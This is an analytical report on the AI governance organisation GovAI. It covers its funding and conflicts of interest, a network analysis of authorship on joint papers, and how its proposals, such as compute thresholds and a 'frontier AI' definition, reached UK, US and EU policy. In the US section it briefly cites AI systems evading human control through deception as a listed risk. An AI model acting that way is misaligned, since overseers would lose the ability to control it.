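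GovAI published work on many subjects besides extreme risks. In 2023 its researchers wrote about whether a few companies might dominate the market for foundation models. In 2025 a project team ran a randomised trial of AI tools for legal work, and GovAI reported productivity gains of 34% to 140% on most of the tasks tested. GovAI does not state in its reports which donors paid for which projects, so Open Philanthropy may not have paid for either of these, but its money did not keep GovAI to a narrow agenda.

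General support does have a disadvantage for a researcher who wants independence. If a funder pays for most of an organisation, losing its support could mean closing programmes and dismissing staff, rather than ending a single project. GovAI's director could approve the imaginary study of licensing, but he would know that Open Philanthropy would soon decide whether to renew its support. Even without a warning from the funder, he could hesitate over a paper that might embarrass it.

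Open Philanthropy had frequent opportunities to reconsider its support. After raising the 2023 grant in July 2024, it recommended new funding in October, November, February, May and June. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that it used these occasions to ask GovAI to change its research.

The general and restricted grants also differ less than their labels imply. GovAI planned to use the June 2025 grant, for general support, "to conduct AI governance research and to develop a talent pipeline". Good Ventures' *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building (February 2025)* (2025) uses the same words to describe the plan for a field-building grant.

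### A small grant for a workshop

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $50,532, about 0.3% of the known total, for a workshop on compute. This is the clearest case of it funding a particular subject, and one of the smallest grants. Open Philanthropy wrote that the participants would include experts on the infrastructure for large models, on governance and on the design of ASICs, chips built for one kind of task. They would discuss ideas for governing compute "that could reduce existential risk from artificial intelligence".

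That subject was broad but had a definite purpose. A workshop on sharing computing power fairly among countries, for instance, would have had different guests and probably different conclusions. Whoever organises a workshop has the first say over its topic, as was the case with the joint papers of 2018 and April 2020. Fifty thousand dollars spent on bringing the right people together early enough can therefore affect research more than a much larger contribution to salaries.

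It is uncertain whether this happened here. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (2024) existed in draft by July 2023, so the workshop came at about the right time to influence it. But Open Philanthropy did not mention a paper when it described the grant, or say who had suggested the workshop. If GovAI asked for the money, the funder was supporting an idea that GovAI's researchers already had. The finished paper also covers much more than existential risk, so if the workshop did contribute, the paper went beyond the workshop's stated purpose.

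### Comments on drafts

Funders can also influence a paper by reading it before publication. *Frontier AI Regulation* thanks Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy in its acknowledgements. This shows that people at GovAI's largest funder had some input into a paper whose lead author worked for GovAI.

The acknowledgement doesn't show that the funder's comments changed anything. The authors also thank Jeremy Howard, whom they failed to persuade, so someone can evidently be thanked without having had much influence. But the authors had less reason to worry about annoying Howard than the funder, since none of them depended on him for their salaries. Only the comments and the successive drafts could show whether the authors treated the funder's suggestions differently from anyone else's.

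Open Philanthropy also had a more formal channel through Ajeya Cotra, who sat on GovAI's advisory board. The seat gave her a say in GovAI's strategy, but it isn't evidence that she was involved in any particular paper.

### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy had ties to companies that the joint papers proposed to regulate. In 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement and stayed until 2021.

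Open Philanthropy also had personal ties to OpenAI, which it disclosed when it announced the OpenAI grant. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, and her brother Dario worked at OpenAI and was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Dario is chief executive and Daniela is president. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Moskovitz, whose foundation supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, as one of the investors.

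Profit is an unlikely motive for Good Ventures, even though a founder had invested in Anthropic and the foundation paid for research that recommended considering licences for frontier models. Licences might protect Anthropic from smaller competitors, but the rules would also have imposed costs on it. Good Ventures' founders intend to spend the foundation's money within their lifetimes, and an investor who wanted to protect a company could find quicker methods than supporting general research at a nonprofit.

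A more plausible concern is that the funder, the researchers and some of the labs' leaders knew one another and all thought that AI might soon become extremely powerful and that the companies at the frontier deserved special attention. The usual safeguards against corruption would not catch a mistake they all made in good faith. They might, for example, all have given too little thought to Howard's fear that their remedies would concentrate power. Reviewers who disagreed with them about AI would have guarded against this better than another declaration of interests.

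GovAI's recusal rules applied to staff and affiliates, but not to a funder's employees who comment on drafts.

### Company money and new donors

GovAI's most direct safeguard is its current policy of not accepting donations from for-profit organisations. It names no frontier lab among its donors from 2023 to 2025. It also advised several AI companies on their safety frameworks in 2024 and 2025. Its accounts of its finances mention donations but no fees for this work.

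The policy is valuable because it removes the most obvious conflict of interest, in which a lab pays for an assessment of its own behaviour. It has two gaps. Anonymous donors were among GovAI's large supporters in both 2023 and 2024, and outsiders cannot check that none of them was a company. The ban on company donations also does not cover people or foundations with a financial interest in a company. GovAI could close the second gap by asking large donors to declare investments in frontier labs and publishing the answers, even if it kept some names secret. That would be less drastic than refusing their money, which might be impractical because so many rich people own shares in technology companies.

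GovAI's other response is to look for more donors. In its report on 2023, GovAI acknowledged it had always relied on a few main funders and said a wider range would make it more resilient. It expected to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024. A year later, it made a similar promise for 2025. In its next report, GovAI named more than a dozen new or promoted operations staff, none with the title of fundraiser, and did not repeat its pledge to diversify. But it directed prospective donors to a new "development" email address, so someone may have taken on the job.

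Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are separate from Open Philanthropy, so their grants help to protect GovAI if Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, leaves. They do less to vary its funders' views, since both, like Open Philanthropy, support work on threats to humanity's long-term future. Even donors who agree about AI can make an organisation more independent, however, because it can then risk offending one of them. GovAI was not yet in that position. In 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended at least $6.2 million for it, more than GovAI had spent in all of 2024.

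## How much joint authorship ran through the GovAI network?

People who listed GovAI or FHI as an affiliation received about one in seven author credits on four well-known joint papers. But people with a past or present tie to either organisation held more than half of the lead author positions on seven such papers. The second share is much higher mainly because many of the lab employees who led these papers had belonged to the GovAI network themselves. Both figures depend heavily on which names and papers one counts.

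### What a broker does

In network research, a broker connects people or groups that would otherwise have little contact. *Two-Mode Brokerage in Policy Networks*, a study of water policy in California, cites an older definition in which brokers help people who lack access or trust deal with each other. Both can be missing in AI governance. An academic may not know whom to ask at a lab, and a lab employee may doubt that an unfamiliar academic will treat the company fairly.

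Formally, a broker is a person with ties to two others who have no tie to each other. In 1989 the sociologists Gould and Fernandez divided brokers into five roles, according to which groups the three people belong to. *brokerage*, the manual page for a program that does this analysis, gives the pattern for each role. The program scores a person by the number of pairs they connect. The examples below treat outside researchers (including GovAI), frontier labs and governments as three groups.

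| Role | Whom the broker connects | What GovAI might do |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Two members of the broker's own group | Introduce a Cambridge researcher to an economist in Washington |
| Itinerant broker | Two members of one other group | Bring together employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Gatekeeper | Someone in another group to someone in the broker's own | Pass a lab's account of how it tests models to university researchers |
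| Representative | Someone in the broker's own group to someone in another | Take the researchers' ideas about outside audits to a lab |
| Liaison | Members of two different groups, neither of them the broker's | Put a lab employee in touch with a civil servant |

GovAI has probably played all five roles, but author lists are better evidence for some than for others. *Frontier AI Regulation* had authors from two frontier labs and many research organisations, so it fits the first four roles. None of its authors listed a government employer, so the evidence that GovAI acts as a liaison comes from its secondments and events. Author lists also can't distinguish a gatekeeper from a representative, because a shared paper doesn't show which way the ideas moved.

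A more awkward problem is that co-authors all have ties to one another, so by the formal definition a single paper contains no brokers. The broker's work happens earlier, when the future authors don't yet know one another, and a successful broker removes the gap that made the broker useful. To find brokers, one has to look at who convened the paper or who appears on several papers.

The roles also depend on how the groups are defined. Suppose Markus Anderljung of GovAI put Jade Leung of OpenAI in touch with Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind. If groups are defined by employer, he was an itinerant broker between two companies. But all three had worked at GovAI, so if the groups are professional communities, he was a coordinator introducing one colleague to another. The author list would be the same whether GovAI joined separate groups or helped one group work together from several offices.

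Fernandez and Gould's study of American health policy, summarised in *Two-Mode Brokerage in Policy Networks*, found that organisations in brokering positions had stronger reputations for influence. Non-governmental organisations benefited from any brokering role, while government bodies benefited only when they connected people outside their own group, perhaps because others expected them to be impartial. GovAI is non-governmental, so this evidence suggests that even introducing researchers to one another could have raised its standing. But an organisation's reputation for influence may differ from its actual effect on policy.

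### One title page, counted four ways

*Frontier AI Regulation* shows how much the coding rules matter. It lists 24 authors, four of whom (17%) give GovAI as an affiliation: Markus Anderljung, Anton Korinek, Jonas Schuett and Robert Trager. Eight (33%) list an AI company or its research arm. Four of these list OpenAI, two list Google DeepMind, one lists Microsoft and one lists Cohere For AI, Cohere's research arm. The remaining 12 come from universities, think tanks, other nonprofits and a law firm.

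Even the number of company authors depends on the counting rule. Gillian Hadfield lists OpenAI last, after three institutions in Toronto, so she might count as an academic under a stricter rule. Yonadav Shavit lists only Harvard, but according to a note, he did the work as an independent contractor for OpenAI, so he would count under a looser rule. Five authors list only a frontier lab, and nine have some tie to an AI company.

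GovAI's share falls to about 10% if credit is divided by affiliation. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which counts papers from AI companies and universities, gives each institution a fraction of a paper based on its share of the authors. One can go further and split each author equally among the affiliations they list. Of the four, only Schuett lists GovAI alone and would count as a full author for it. Anderljung and Trager would each count as half, and Korinek as a third, giving GovAI 2.3 of the 24 authors.

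Leung, Barnhart, Cullen O'Keefe and Miles Brundage all signed as lab employees but had previously held a post or affiliation at GovAI or FHI. They were four of the five authors who listed only a frontier lab; the fifth was Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind. Counting these four raises the GovAI network's share to at least eight of the 24 authors, or 33%. The number could be higher, because other authors may have had a fellowship or affiliation that is harder to trace.

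Five of the six conveners at the top of the list belonged to the network, all except Jess Whittlestone, but only three of the other 18 authors did. Judged only by their current employers, the conveners look varied, with two from GovAI, two from OpenAI, one from Google DeepMind and one from a British think tank.

The larger count also has a weakness, because it treats past ties as permanent. By the time the paper came out, Brundage and Leung had each spent about two years or more with new colleagues and an employer whose interests differed from GovAI's. The larger count is therefore a good measure of who already knew whom, but not of whose views the authors shared.

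### Who led seven joint papers?

Three other joint papers had authors who listed FHI: seven of 26 on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in 2018, five of 59 on *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* in 2020 and one of eight on *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* later that year. Including *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had four GovAI authors out of 24, the total is 17 of 117 author credits, or 15%.

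But signatures are a crude measure of influence, so the table below looks at the people who led each paper. It is an original count, not a published statistic, and it uses these rules:

- The leading authors are the corresponding authors of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, the six authors with special roles in *Frontier AI Regulation*, and the eight primary authors of *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. For the three papers written largely at DeepMind, they are the first three names.
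- Employers are those listed on the paper. People who worked for a company as contractors, or had worked there earlier, do not count as company staff.
- The wider network includes everyone with a known past or present post, fellowship or affiliation at GovAI, its predecessors or FHI. These figures are minimums.
- One person can count both as company staff and as a member of the wider network.

| Paper | First author's employer | Leading authors | List GovAI or FHI | Wider network | Company staff | Also led another of the seven |
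|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) | FHI | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Avin, Brundage |
| *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) | OpenAI | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Avin, Belfield, Brundage |
| *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) | FHI | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | None |
| *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023) | Google DeepMind | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | None |
| *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) | GovAI | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 | Anderljung, Barnhart, O'Keefe |
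| *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) | Google DeepMind | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Barnhart |
| *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) | OpenAI | 8 | 3 | 5 | 3 | Anderljung, Belfield, Brundage, O'Keefe |
| All seven | | 30 | 9 | 17 | 14 | |

People who listed GovAI or FHI as an affiliation at the time filled nine of the 30 leading places (30%). The wider network filled at least 17 (57%). The additional eight all went to OpenAI or Google DeepMind staff who already had ties to GovAI or FHI, and they make up more than half of the 14 places held by company staff.

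The 30 places belong to 23 people, 12 of whom are in the wider network. Six people led more than one paper. Four of them (Brundage, Anderljung, Barnhart and O'Keefe) belong to the network, and the other two, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield, were at Cambridge. Cambridge's importance is easy to miss when focusing on GovAI. Avin and Belfield together have four of the 30 places, as many as Anderljung and Barnhart together.

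The split between companies and the network also depends on the rule for assigning papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of 80 papers, assigns a paper to a company if the first author works there or the company publishes it on its website. By first author alone, four of the seven papers would belong to companies and three to FHI or GovAI. But five of the seven first authors had a tie to the network, counting Brundage at OpenAI and Toby Shevlane at DeepMind.

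Under that rule, credit for *Frontier AI Regulation* also depends on the alphabetical order of names. If Anderljung's name had begun with C, Barnhart would have come first, and the paper would have counted as Google DeepMind's.

*Two-Mode Brokerage in Policy Networks* suggests a way to trace ties between papers. Its method maps people or organisations as one kind of point and the things they take part in as another, with lines only between the two kinds. Applied to the joint papers, it would link each author to the papers they signed. This would show that Allan Dafoe signed five of the seven papers and that he and Anderljung, between them, signed all seven. A map of which authors had ever written together would hide this, because one line between two people might represent a single paper or several.

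### Large papers create too many ties

The usual way to build a network from author lists is to count pairs of coauthors, but this exaggerates the importance of papers with many authors. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, with eight authors, creates 28 pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2), while a paper with 24 authors creates 276. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, with 59, creates 1,711, though many of those coauthors may never have spoken to each other.

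Counting pairs of co-authors also inflates the share of any group that signs large papers. The eight network members on *Frontier AI Regulation* were a third of its authors, but 156 of the 276 pairs, or 57%, include at least one of them. It would therefore be true that most of the paper's collaborations involved the GovAI network, even though two-thirds of its authors had no known connection to the network.

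In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman studied co-authorship in physics, biomedicine and computer science. In a database of high-energy physics, where experiments need large teams, papers averaged nine authors and scientists averaged 173 collaborators over five years. In an archive of purely theoretical work in the same field, papers averaged two authors and scientists averaged fewer than four collaborators. Newman's extreme case is a paper with 1,000 authors, which creates 499,500 pairs of co-authors.

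He proposed giving less weight to a tie from a longer paper. If a paper has *n* authors, each pair on it gets a weight of 1/(*n* − 1), as though every author divided their time equally among the others. If two people have written several papers together, their weights add up:

weight of a tie = sum of 1/(*n* − 1) over all the papers the two people share

In Newman's example, two scientists share three papers with four, two and three authors, so their tie has a weight of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2, or 11/6. With this weighting, each author's ties on a paper add up to one, however many coauthors there are. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* has six times as many pairs as *Frontier AI Regulation*, but its ties have only about two and a half times the total weight. Adding up the ties author by author again gives the network's eight members a third of the total weight for *Frontier AI Regulation*.

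The weighting can go wrong when a few people do most of the work. Brundage and Avin both signed the papers of 2018 and April 2020 and *Frontier AI Regulation*. Newman's formula gives their tie a weight of 1/25 + 1/58 + 1/23, or about 0.10. Dafoe and Edward Hughes of DeepMind get 1/7, or 0.14, for *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* alone. By this measure Brundage and Avin have the weaker tie, although they helped lead two papers together. Newman called the assumption of equal time a rough approximation. For the joint papers, the notes on who did what are better evidence of a tie's strength than the length of the author list.

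### Papers chosen because GovAI took part

The choice of papers is a more serious source of distortion. The table includes only papers with at least one author from the GovAI network, so none of the seven could show a share of zero. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* had eight authors, so the lowest possible share was one in eight, which was FHI's share. It is also less surprising than it looks that at least one of Dafoe and Anderljung co-wrote each paper, since Dafoe founded GovAI and Anderljung leads its policy work.

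The figures therefore describe the network's place in these papers, not the share of all joint papers on AI governance that involved GovAI. Measuring that share would require collecting every governance paper from a given period with authors from both a lab and an outside institution, whether or not GovAI took part, and counting those that involved GovAI.

Some studies of the field start from a list of organisations instead. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) adds papers from 35 labs, including GovAI, and from some individual authors to its collection of AI safety research. This is a reasonable way to find AI safety papers, but using the collection to measure GovAI's importance would be circular, because GovAI's papers were included by design.

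Joint work also took place outside the GovAI network. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a well-known critique of large language models, had among its authors Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who worked at Google when they wrote it. A sample that started from GovAI's publications would miss this paper. A complete list of joint papers would contain many like it, and each would lower GovAI's share.

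The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 was a much larger project than any of the seven papers, with 96 authors led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. At least two of them (about 2%), Ben Garfinkel and Sam Manning, worked at GovAI. That share understates GovAI's involvement. According to GovAI, one of its research scholars, Ben Clifford, had been project manager for an earlier version of the report, which involved 30 countries. A count of authors would probably leave out an organiser like Clifford, even though organisers can matter a great deal to a project.

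GovAI listed 37 publications, reports and working papers for the 15 months to March 2024. At least five were joint papers, and at least four of these had a first author at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. One of the four, the proceedings of a workshop on confidence-building measures, is not among the seven papers in the table. Most of the 37 were smaller projects by GovAI's own researchers and their academic collaborators, on subjects from data centres to China's language models.

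People from GovAI made up a larger share of the authors on papers that GovAI wrote mainly by itself. Its report on open-sourcing had 22 authors. Eight of them appear among GovAI's staff, scholars and affiliated researchers in May 2024, and a ninth, Emma Bluemke, had recently left. Those nine were 41% of the authors, compared with 17% for *Frontier AI Regulation*. The joint papers did bring in many people from outside GovAI, even if those who led them often knew each other already.

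### What published studies have found

Researchers have mapped coauthorship in neighbouring fields, but none of the following studies measures GovAI's position. In the most relevant one, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined how often people who study AI safety (such as how to keep powerful systems under control) write papers with people who study AI ethics (such as bias and accountability).

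Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 terms associated with safety and 102 associated with ethics, and had a language model reject accidental matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They classed authors as "pure" safety or "pure" ethics if their papers contained only one kind of term, and as mixed otherwise. To study who wrote with whom, they kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

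The study found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. The 1% of authors with the most connections appeared on 58% of the shortest coauthor chains between safety and ethics researchers. Only 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

Roytburg and Miller correctly conclude that contact between the two fields depends on a few brokers, but the division between safety and ethics explains little of those brokers' importance. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the top 1% of authors still lay on 52.9% of the chains, almost as many as before. Coauthorship networks tend to be concentrated in this way. Newman found that in a large archive of physics papers, an average of 64% of the shortest paths to a scientist passed through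 a single collaborator of that scientist. A high figure for GovAI would therefore mean little without a similar comparison. Also, 51% of the authors in Roytburg and Miller's network had used terms from both fields, so the two communities may be less separate than the headline figure implies.

Their method would miss much of the joint work discussed here. It leaves out preprints and company reports, and *Frontier AI Regulation* came out as a white paper. It also leaves out anyone with only one paper in the collection, which might include lawyers and former officials brought in to work on a single governance paper.

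*Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers papers that companies and universities wrote together for leading AI conferences. Microsoft Research Asia and the Alibaba Group produced the most. The study's map links two institutions only if they shared more than five papers, and Google and Meta do not appear on it, although both had published many papers with academics. This threshold keeps the map readable but favours institutions that work repeatedly with the same partner. It would leave out a small nonprofit that wrote one important paper with each of five labs.

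*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* may help explain why the same few people kept leading the joint papers. Between January 2020 and March 2025, safety and reliability made up about 20% of the companies' research on generative AI and 14% of the universities'. The companies focused on model testing and alignment, and gave policy and governance low priority. If the labs employed few people who wrote about governance, outsiders had few potential coauthors there, several of whom had come from GovAI or FHI.

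## Which of the proposals reached law and policy?

Governments have adopted several measures that the joint papers discussed, including safety testing, reporting duties and thresholds based on computing power. The strictest measure in *Frontier AI Regulation* was requiring a licence to develop or release a frontier model, and none of the laws described below does so. The clearest traces of that paper are in a British definition from September 2023 and an American executive order from October 2023. Britain changed its definition within two months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, although some of its wording survives in state law.

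### A test for influence

A law may resemble a paper because its drafters had read the paper. But both may also have borrowed from an earlier source, or the drafters may have reached the same answer by themselves. Four kinds of evidence help to separate these explanations:

- An official document cites the paper. This shows that someone involved knew of it, but not that it changed anyone's mind.
- The texts match. An unusual phrase is better evidence than a round number or an ordinary word.
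- Someone connected with the paper took part in the drafting. This shows an opportunity to influence the text, though rarely who wrote which sentence.
- Nobody had proposed the idea earlier. If somebody had, the paper may have helped to spread the idea but did not originate it.

GovAI's claims are mostly about citations. In its report on 2023, GovAI wrote that expert witnesses had cited *Frontier AI Regulation* in testimony to both houses of Congress, and that the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI had also cited it. GovAI links to Senate testimony by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in July 2023 and House testimony by Samuel Hammond, a think-tank economist, that December. The testimony doesn't show that Congress relied on the paper. Bengio also chaired the scientific report, and a GovAI research scholar had been project manager for an early version of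 it, so the three citations are less independent than they look.

GovAI also wrote that its report on open-sourcing was "referenced in the EU AI Act trilogue", the negotiations in which European institutions settled the text of the law. GovAI didn't say who had referred to the report or why. Trilogue meetings are private, so the claim is hard to check.

### "Frontier AI" in British policy

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, mainly to help the country build and use the technology. According to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would pay for infrastructure and public service procurement, and the first pilots in public services would start within six months.

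On 7 September 2023 the UK government renamed its AI taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to a ministerial statement, the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI. The taskforce's *First progress report* (2023) described its mission as building a research team that could do this. The report argued that a neutral third party had to develop the evaluations, because otherwise companies would be assessing their own systems.

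The technology news site UKTN (2023) quoted the definition of frontier AI that went with the new name. That definition is very close to the one Anderljung and colleagues had published two months earlier. By October the government had a different one, which appears in *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), a paper by its science office, GO-Science, for the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety.

| Part of the definition | *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | Taskforce, September 2023 | Summit paper, October 2023 |
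|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | "highly capable foundation models" | "highly capable foundation models" | "highly capable general-purpose AI models" |
| What sets it apart | "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks" | "dangerous capabilities that are sufficient to severely threaten" | Able to "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" |
| What is at risk | "public safety and global security" | "public safety and global security" | Not part of the definition |

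Two groups are unlikely to choose the same words in the same order independently, so somebody in government had probably read the paper or spoken to one of its authors.

It is less clear who passed the wording on. GovAI says that in 2023 it wrote memos for British officials and seconded staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which oversaw the taskforce, but it doesn't say what they worked on. The department needed help, because it had only one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, when the taskforce's chair arrived in June 2023, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Jade Leung, who helped lead the paper while at OpenAI, cannot have supplied the definition as an official, because she didn't join the government until October.

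The paper may also have influenced the government through the companies, since some of their employees had helped lead it. Four companies also announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. The matching text is therefore good evidence that the paper influenced the government, but weaker evidence that GovAI did.

In May, the DeepMind-led paper *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* had already used "frontier" for models that were close to or beyond the most capable existing models and differed from them in some way, such as scale or design. The government's October definition is closer to this one than to the July one. It is also easier to apply, since an official can compare a model with its rivals without deciding how dangerous it is. But it covers the most capable current models even if they are harmless.

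The October definition lasted longer. Companies and governments used a slightly changed version of it at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. GovAI's researchers, by then following the government's wording, did the same in *From Principles to Rules*.

The term "frontier AI" affected what the Bletchley summit discussed in November 2023. Three of the UK government's five objectives mentioned frontier AI, and the summit concentrated on risks from the most powerful systems. GovAI had published advice on what the summit should achieve, and it spoke at the event. The government did not adopt every worry associated with the term, however. It wrote in its summit paper that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, but that many experts thought one highly unlikely. The term also has critics. Helfrich urges readers to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'" in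 the title of a 2024 article, which *From Principles to Rules* cites.

### From standards to voluntary commitments

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, also written for the Bletchley summit, set out nine practices for companies. Several resemble the safety standards in *Frontier AI Regulation*, including testing models for dangerous capabilities, sharing information about them, protecting them from theft and monitoring misuse. Others, such as making AI-generated material identifiable, address different problems.

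Most of these ideas had earlier sources, including the joint papers of 2018 and 2020. The first practice on the list, "responsible capability scaling", means planning how to manage risk as models become more capable. It closely resembles the "responsible scaling policy" that Anthropic had published in September 2023, so the government may have taken the idea from that company.

At Seoul, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks of this kind, and GovAI then helped put the promise into practice. According to its report on 2024, it commented on some of the companies' frameworks, and in November 2024 it ran a conference on them with the AI Security Institute, with about 100 participants and presentations on 51 papers. Unlike proposing a policy, this work meant that GovAI's researchers could affect how demanding a commitment the companies had already made would be.

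### Reporting duties in the United States

Governments soon went beyond definitions and promises. These are the main legal measures, with their status in October 2026:

| Measure | Compute threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations | Tell the government about training, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk (2024) | 10^25 | Evaluate models, reduce risks and report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025 and enforcement powers in August 2026 |
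| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | 10^26 | Publish safety information, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The executive order President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 defined "dual-use foundation models" partly by what they might be able to do. It gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to create weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". *Frontier AI Regulation* lists the same three examples in the same sequence, along with a fourth, persuasive disinformation. Its example on evading human control contains the phrase "through means of deception and obfuscation".

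This is the best textual evidence of influence on any of the four measures in the table. The shared threshold is weaker evidence, because anyone who wanted a round number above every existing model might have chosen it. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested lowering the threshold by formula as algorithms improve, but the order instead required the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions regularly.

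The best-documented outside contributor to the order was RAND, the American think tank, not GovAI. According to a letter from Senator Ted Cruz to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Matheny had said that RAND helped the White House draft the order. Politico had reported that RAND supplied "substantial" written drafts and was particularly involved in section 4, which contained the reporting duties. A RAND spokesperson described a smaller role, giving initial recommendations for some provisions.

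Cruz opposed the order and spent much of his letter accusing the Biden administration of censorship, so his interpretation should be treated with caution. He also wrote that the order included all six recommendations that another RAND official had made to Congress. But that official testified in September 2023, two months after *Frontier AI Regulation* came out, so the testimony cannot show that RAND had the ideas first.

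Matheny's earlier testimony is better evidence of that. Anderljung and colleagues quoted him calling for a licensing regime that took account of how much compute developers used. Matheny, RAND's chief executive, thus influenced the paper, or at least supported its case, before RAND helped to write the order. The paper may then have influenced RAND's drafts. GovAI and RAND also had people and a funder in common. Tasha McCauley, one of GovAI's advisers, worked part-time at RAND, and Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023.

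Other critics have looked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the think tank where Helen Toner works. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* discusses the think tank's ties to Matheny and to Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI. The Examiner cautions that such ties do not prove that the think tank or its donors dictated officials' opinions, and the same caution applies to GovAI.

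GovAI also answered government requests for comment on AI policy, sent the Commerce Department advice on semiconductor export controls, and in January 2024 joined a consortium that advised the government's new AI safety institute. Anyone may answer a public request for comment, so these submissions show what GovAI wanted without showing whether it influenced policy.

### A rule that came first

GovAI's own evidence suggests an earlier source for the proposal that cloud companies should have to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, much as banks must identify theirs. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed this in 2023, and GovAI described such measures in its report for that year as "now being explored by the US government".

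GovAI's link for this leads to an executive order from January 2021, in Trump's first term. It told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, mainly to stop hackers from renting servers anonymously. The government therefore had the basic idea more than two years before Egan and Heim's paper, which applied it to frontier AI. The 2023 order also moved toward this by requiring reports about foreign customers who trained large models, but it appeared only days after the paper, so the paper is unlikely to have been the source.

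*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* came out in February 2024, so the finished paper cannot have inspired the order either. Officials could have seen an earlier draft, but there is no public evidence that they did.

### European rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed a similar approach.

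However, European legislators were already working on general-purpose AI when the paper appeared. In their notes, Anderljung and colleagues said they avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because the Act already used it, and they cited the European Parliament's proposal for an AI Office. Negotiators agreed on the Act's compute threshold later, in December 2023, several weeks after Biden's order, and set it ten times lower than the order's. It probably covered some existing models, whereas no model had reached the American threshold. The paper may have helped to make compute thresholds respectable, but neither the number nor the rest of the Act came from it.

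GovAI's part in carrying out the Act is much better documented. The Act leaves many details to a code of practice, which gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. In 2024 the European Commission chose independent experts to lead the drafting, and Markus Anderljung became a vice-chair. He worked in the group on companies' internal risk management, chaired by Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

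The finished code came out in July 2025. A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter agrees to write a safety framework, test its models, normally involve independent evaluators, and decide in advance what level of risk it would accept. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

These commitments are close to the standards that Anderljung proposed in 2023, and he helped draft the code, so two of the four kinds of evidence are strong. But the Act already required evaluations and risk reduction, and similar company frameworks existed before the drafting began. Other experts also helped draft the code, and companies, governments and campaigners commented on successive drafts. Anderljung probably had the most influence on the details of how companies should manage risk, but outsiders cannot tell which of those details were his.

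Other GovAI staff have advised the Commission's research service on which models the Act covers. According to GovAI's report on 2025, Alan Chan has also begun contributing to a second code, which deals with telling people when they are interacting with AI.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties are separate from the ones for general-purpose models.

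### The order's wording in state law

California's law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", wording that also appears in Biden's order. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives the same number in a shorter form, so legislators almost certainly took the wording from the order or a bill that copied it. If the paper influenced the order, it also indirectly influenced California's law.

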